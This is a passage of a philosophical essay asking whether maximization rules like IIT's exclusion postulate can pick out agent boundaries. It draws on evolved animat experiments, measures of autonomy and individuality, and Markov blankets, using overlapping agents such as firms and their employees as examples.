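Firms sign contracts and sue one another, and their employees act as well. If a firm's φs is lower than that of its employees' brains, the firm is not a complex. If it became higher, the employees would lose their boundaries. Neither result fits what we know about firms. However well a firm is coordinated, its accountant can still embezzle, and the firm can still sue the accountant. The same accountant may also belong to a trade union and a choir, so agents made of people can overlap without one containing the other.

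### Evolved brains with the same skill

The neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis, first author of the 2023 version of IIT, has looked for boundaries inside simulated creatures called animats. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes an experiment in which 50 separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations in a world where blocks fell one at a time. The animats had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each had a small brain of logic gates, with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden units.

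Thirteen populations each produced an animat that never made a mistake. Six of these animats had brains with feedback, and the others solved the task without it. Albantakis compares one brain of each kind. In the first, two hidden units affect each other and form a complex. In the second, signals run only forwards, so its Φ is zero under the 2014 version of IIT. Albantakis concludes that any border around a particular set of the second brain's elements would be arbitrary.

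Albantakis argues from this that only the integrated brain is an autonomous entity, although an observer may find it useful to say that both animats have the goal of catching small blocks. The experiment shows that two brains can perform equally well when only one contains a complex, but it doesn't settle whether the other animat acts, which depends on whether agency requires integration. Someone who defines an agent by what it can achieve would count both animats as agents.

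Integration seemed to help with harder tasks. Animats evolved more integrated brains when they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid those of sizes 4 and 5, which takes more memory. Albantakis suggests that integrated brains need fewer elements and connections than feed-forward brains that do the same job. This is a reason to expect many evolved agents to contain complexes, but an agent's boundary could still lie well outside its complex.

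### An agent whose motors are outside it

In *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), Albantakis, Massari and colleagues examine one animat in more detail. The animat handles 97.7% of blocks correctly, and its brain works like that of the best performer on the harder task in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014). At a coarse grain, the brain has two sensors, three hidden units (A, B and C) and two motors. At a fine grain, it has 72 elements, mostly simple logic gates. Each hidden unit and motor consists of 10 to 17 of these gates, which update four times for every step the animat takes.

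The 43 gates that make up A, B and C have a Φ of only 0.032, because cutting one connection between two gates hardly affects the rest. The same cut has a larger effect when A, B and C are treated as three units, so the coarse description has a higher Φ. The boundary encloses the same 43 gates under both descriptions.

The sensors and motors lie outside this boundary. The hidden units never affect the sensors, and the motors never affect the hidden units, so any set that includes a sensor or a motor has a Φ of zero. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors "technically form part of the environment," yet they define the animat's actions as the states of its motors. On this account, the agent's actions take place in its environment, which is odd if the boundary is supposed to separate an agent from what it acts on.

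They also acknowledge that they have not found the overall maximum. One-way connections rule out every larger set, but a smaller set of gates or a description at an intermediate grain might have a higher Φ. There were too many possibilities to check.

They then trace what caused the animat to move left, using a method from *When is an action caused from within?* (2019). To move left, the animat turns its first motor on and leaves its second off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has its own cause, but nothing causes the combination. At the coarse grain, the combination is caused by the earlier state of one sensor together with A and C. This cause crosses the boundary of the complex, since it includes a sensor outside and leaves out B, which is inside, so the most integrated set is not the set that caused the action.

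### Three kinds of autonomy

Researchers have proposed many other measures of autonomy, and *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares a range of them on animats that had evolved to follow a path. Symbols along the path told the animat when to turn left or right. In the easiest version of the task, the two symbols had fixed meanings. In a second version, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so it helped to remember them, and a third version did the same with four symbols. Albantakis ran 50 evolutions for each version and took one animat from each evolution. In the three versions, 50, 31 and 16 animats completed every path, which left 97 to compare.

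Albantakis sorts the measures into three groups. Measures of self-determination show how much a system determines its own next state. Measures of closure show whether it forms an entity separate from its environment. Measures of agency show how much its actions come from its internal mechanisms rather than from outside.

The measures often disagreed. One measure of self-determination is how much of the animat's state its recent sensor inputs leave unexplained, based only on observed behaviour. It was roughly 0 bits in the easiest version of the task and 1 bit in the other two, and hardly differed between animats with the same task. A causal version, calculated by setting the units to every possible state, varied a great deal between such animats. The first measure seems to reflect what the task demands, and the second how a particular brain meets them.

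Φ also didn't clearly correlate with measures of closure that track how much information flows in from outside. The agency measure, which is the hidden units' share in causing the motors' states, didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy.

Two of the animats from the easiest task show why this matters. One had a Φ of zero, but its hidden units contributed a large share of the causes of its movements. The other had a moderate Φ, but its hidden units contributed little. Only the second animat contained an integrated whole, even though the first animat's movements came more from within.

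All 97 animats had at least one hidden unit that affected its own next state. Brains with no larger loop still scored zero because Albantakis used the 2014 version of IIT, which does not allow single-unit complexes. The 2023 version does allow them, so under it some of these brains might contain one or more. It is hard to believe that this change in the theory gave any of the animats an agent boundary.

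### What a maximization rule has to specify

A maximization rule need not use IIT's formulas, but it does need a quantity to maximize, a class of candidates, a grain, a way to handle ties, and a reason why candidates with lower values don't count. The rule could discover existing boundaries if the facts about agency settle all five, but the theorist has to choose any that the facts leave open.

The quantity is already a problem, because self-determination, closure and agency come apart even in tiny animats. Staying within IIT doesn't remove the choice. In the eight-unit network described earlier, suppose we maximize intrinsic information, the strength with which a set specifies its own past and future, and skip the step that cuts the set at its weakest link. The 2023 formulas give these scores:

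| Set | φs | Intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The ring, A to E | 0.12 | about 0.52 |
| The ring and F together | below 0.12 | about 0.56 |
| G and H | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With φs, the selection procedure finds three systems, and it separates F from the ring because the connections between them are very weak. With intrinsic information, the ring and F together score highest in the first round, so the procedure finds only two systems. (All eight units together score about 0.2, because G and H are so noisy.) Someone who thinks an agent must be integrated has a reason to prefer φs, while someone who thinks an agent is whatever has most control over its own future might prefer intrinsic information. They could agree on every fact about the eight units and still disagree about which sets are agents.

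*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also finds agents by optimization, but it optimizes a different quantity. A researcher chooses the agent's boundary and the description of its interior together. Outside influences may enter only through the boundary, and among the options that meet this and other conditions, the best is the one with the least physical waste. This criterion suits agents better than φs does because it takes account of what the system is for. But the optimum is supposed to serve the system's own goals, and a firm and its accountant have different goals, so we would need to know which system we were asking about before we could find its boundary.

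Anyone applying a maximization rule must also choose what kinds of candidates to compare. IIT compares sets of physical units, which suits a theory about what is conscious at a single moment, but agents often outlast their parts. A firm can honour a contract 30 years after signing it, when none of the original staff remain, so it can't be identical to any fixed set of people. Abel and colleagues make the related point that whether software finds an agent in a causal model can depend on which variables the modeller included.

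Facts about agency are more useful for choosing a grain. The 72-element animat moves only once every four updates of its gates, so there is a natural timescale for describing its actions. But people act on several timescales at once. An author may press a key in a fraction of a second, finish a chapter in a month and write a novel in three years. The key press is part of writing the novel, and it would be strange to say that only the one with the highest score was really an action.

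Ties between overlapping candidates cause little trouble for agents. Two committees that share some members might be equally well organised, and both could still pass resolutions. IIT's rule would exclude both because neither is better organised than the other. A theorist could adopt that rule for agents, but nothing about committees supports it.

### Why should the losers not count?

The final requirement is the hardest to meet. The double-counting argument looks weak for agents, even if it works for conscious subjects. When an accountant signs a firm's tax return, both the accountant and the firm have acted, and we can say so without counting the one signature twice. A court may hold both responsible if the return is false.

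The main arguments against overlapping subjects don't apply to overlapping agents. Mørch's argument depends on what it is for experiences to occur together, and a firm can act without having any experiences. The argument from the exclusion axiom depends on an experience having definite borders. Even if both arguments succeeded, they wouldn't settle whether a cell can act inside a body that is also acting. The exclusion postulate could therefore be true of consciousness without being true of agency.

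Everyday agents might fit IIT's looser category of extrinsic entities, which only have to score higher than most competing candidates. Tononi and colleagues think the cells, organisms, groups and societies that scientists study probably belong to this category, which would explain why they are useful to study. But the category includes familiar agents only because it allows overlap, so a body and one of its cells can both belong to it, as can a firm and its accountant.

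### Individuals inside individuals

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that individuality comes in degrees, can appear at any level of organisation, and can be nested. The paper aims to recognise biological individuals without relying on features such as cell membranes. Its examples include ant colonies, viruses and the human body, which consists of about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes.

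Their basic idea is that an individual carries information about itself into the future. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and I the mutual information between two things. They define three measures:

organismal individuality = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

colonial individuality = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

environmental determination = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

Krakauer and colleagues use three measures of individuality. The first is how well the system's present state predicts its next one. The second is how much the system's state improves a prediction based on the environment, and the third is how much the environment improves a prediction based on the system. A system that shares a lot of information with its surroundings can score high on the first measure and low on the second, so Krakauer and colleagues describe different forms of individuality and don't look for one correct measure.

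We could try to turn this into a maximization rule by scoring every possible division. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables between a system and its environment, which is 254 for eight variables. But Krakauer and colleagues show that the organismal and colonial measures never fall when the system expands. Suppose two unconnected units are each equally likely to start on or off, and each stays in its starting state. On the organismal measure, each unit scores 1 bit and the pair scores 2, so the rule would select the pair even though the units don't interact.

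Krakauer and colleagues say that we would have to add a penalty for size to get a precise boundary. The obvious penalty is to divide each score by the number of units, but then the two units and the pair all tie at 1. A slightly higher penalty would favour the single units, and a slightly lower one the pair. Their theory doesn't specify which penalty is right, and they aren't trying to find a single best division.

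In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) apply the organismal measure to simulated species that evolve together. They ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate and scored groups of different sizes, adjusting for size. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, just below the point where no stable populations survive, single species scored highest.

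Rajpal and colleagues look for a maximum, but they don't exclude the candidates that score lower. When a group of six scores highest, they conclude that natural selection may be acting on groups, and they allow that it can act on several levels at once. We can use a maximum to identify the most cohesive level without implying that the other levels contain no individuals.

### Markov blankets

Another proposal comes from neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Roughly, it treats systems that persist as if they were reducing the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. Under this principle, a system's boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates inside from outside. Once we know the blanket's state, learning about the outside gives us no further information about the inside, and vice versa.

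The 2021 comparison notes that an animat's sensors and motors form a Markov blanket in the traditional, causal sense. This places them at the edge of the agent, which in this respect fits the ordinary idea of an agent better than IIT, which places them in the environment. But the animats don't meet the free energy principle's stricter requirements, because they don't organise or maintain themselves. Albantakis leaves open whether the principle can usefully describe a system with fixed wiring.

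Markov blankets also don't pick out a unique boundary. In a network of causes and effects, every variable has a blanket, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Sets of variables have blankets too, so a cell, an organ and a body could each have one. To get a single agent, a theorist would need a further rule for choosing between blankets, and would face the same five requirements.

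*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) links IIT to active inference, the account of perception and action associated with the free energy principle. The link is maximum caliber, a method for assigning probabilities to a system's possible histories. Among the assignments that fit what we know, the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond that knowledge. Kearney defines information as the gap between this assignment and what the system actually does. This definition reproduces the probabilities that the 2014 version of IIT uses for causes and effects. Under certain assumptions about random motion, the same kind of calculation is also the mathematical counterpart of active inference.

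But Kearney's result doesn't show that complexes and Markov blankets have the same boundaries. The exclusion postulate selects among systems, whereas maximum caliber selects among probability assignments for a system already given. Two theories can calculate information in the same way but apply the calculation to different sets of units.

Kearney also cites an experiment on lab-grown neurons in which Φ had a correlation of 0.879 with a measure of how much the network was updating its predictions. This suggests that integration is related to learning, but it doesn't show how to draw the boundary between a learner and its environment.

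### The case for a single winner

The best argument for a maximization rule may be that the alternatives are too permissive. Abel and colleagues argue that we can measure agency only relative to a frame, a set of choices about where the boundary lies, which variables matter, and what counts as a goal or as adapting. They point out that we can describe even a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises similar doubts about detecting goals in AI systems. Tests of behaviour depend on how researchers define goals and agents, and tests of a model's internal states depend on what those states mean.

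These arguments show that some choice is necessary, but not that every choice is equally good. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame we can defend. One such principle is "Use the frame in which the system is most integrated", which gives the same answer whatever the observer wants. That independence is a strong attraction for someone who thinks agents are as real as rivers. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also favors agents that determine their own actions over an account on which agency depends on an observer's point of view.

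A second argument is based on control. A body can't walk left and right at the same time, so two parts of a brain can't both have final control over its legs. This gives some support to the idea that only one agent controls each set of muscles. But the argument excludes only candidates that would move the body differently. A brain and the same brain minus one neuron would always produce the same movements, so the argument gives no reason to exclude either. It also doesn't apply when one agent carries out another's plan, as when a firm decides to close a shop and the manager locks the door.

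A third argument makes agency depend on consciousness. If only conscious subjects can truly act, and subjects never overlap, then agents never overlap. The controller, the white blood cell and the firm would be agents only in a loose sense. This view is consistent, and Tononi and colleagues' defence of free will suggests it. But it depends on the doubtful claim that only complexes can really cause anything. Biologists and lawyers would also need another word for what cells and firms do.

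None of these arguments requires a ban on all overlap. We mostly want to avoid counting a vast number of nearly identical agents where there seems to be one, and a weaker rule can help with this. Under one such rule, a set counts as an agent only if it scores higher than every set made by adding or removing one unit. Two sets that differ by a single unit can't both pass, because each would have to outscore the other. But a firm and its accountant differ by many units, so both could pass.

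The weaker rule still needs a quantity, a class of candidates and a grain. It also allows two sets that differ by two units to both count as agents, so a theorist who wanted fewer agents would have to decide how different two sets must be before both can count. Because the rule compares a set with sets that include one unit from outside, whether a set is an agent could still depend on its surroundings. This is easier to accept for agents than for conscious subjects, because a department that merges into a larger one may stop being a separate agent without anyone's experience having to end.
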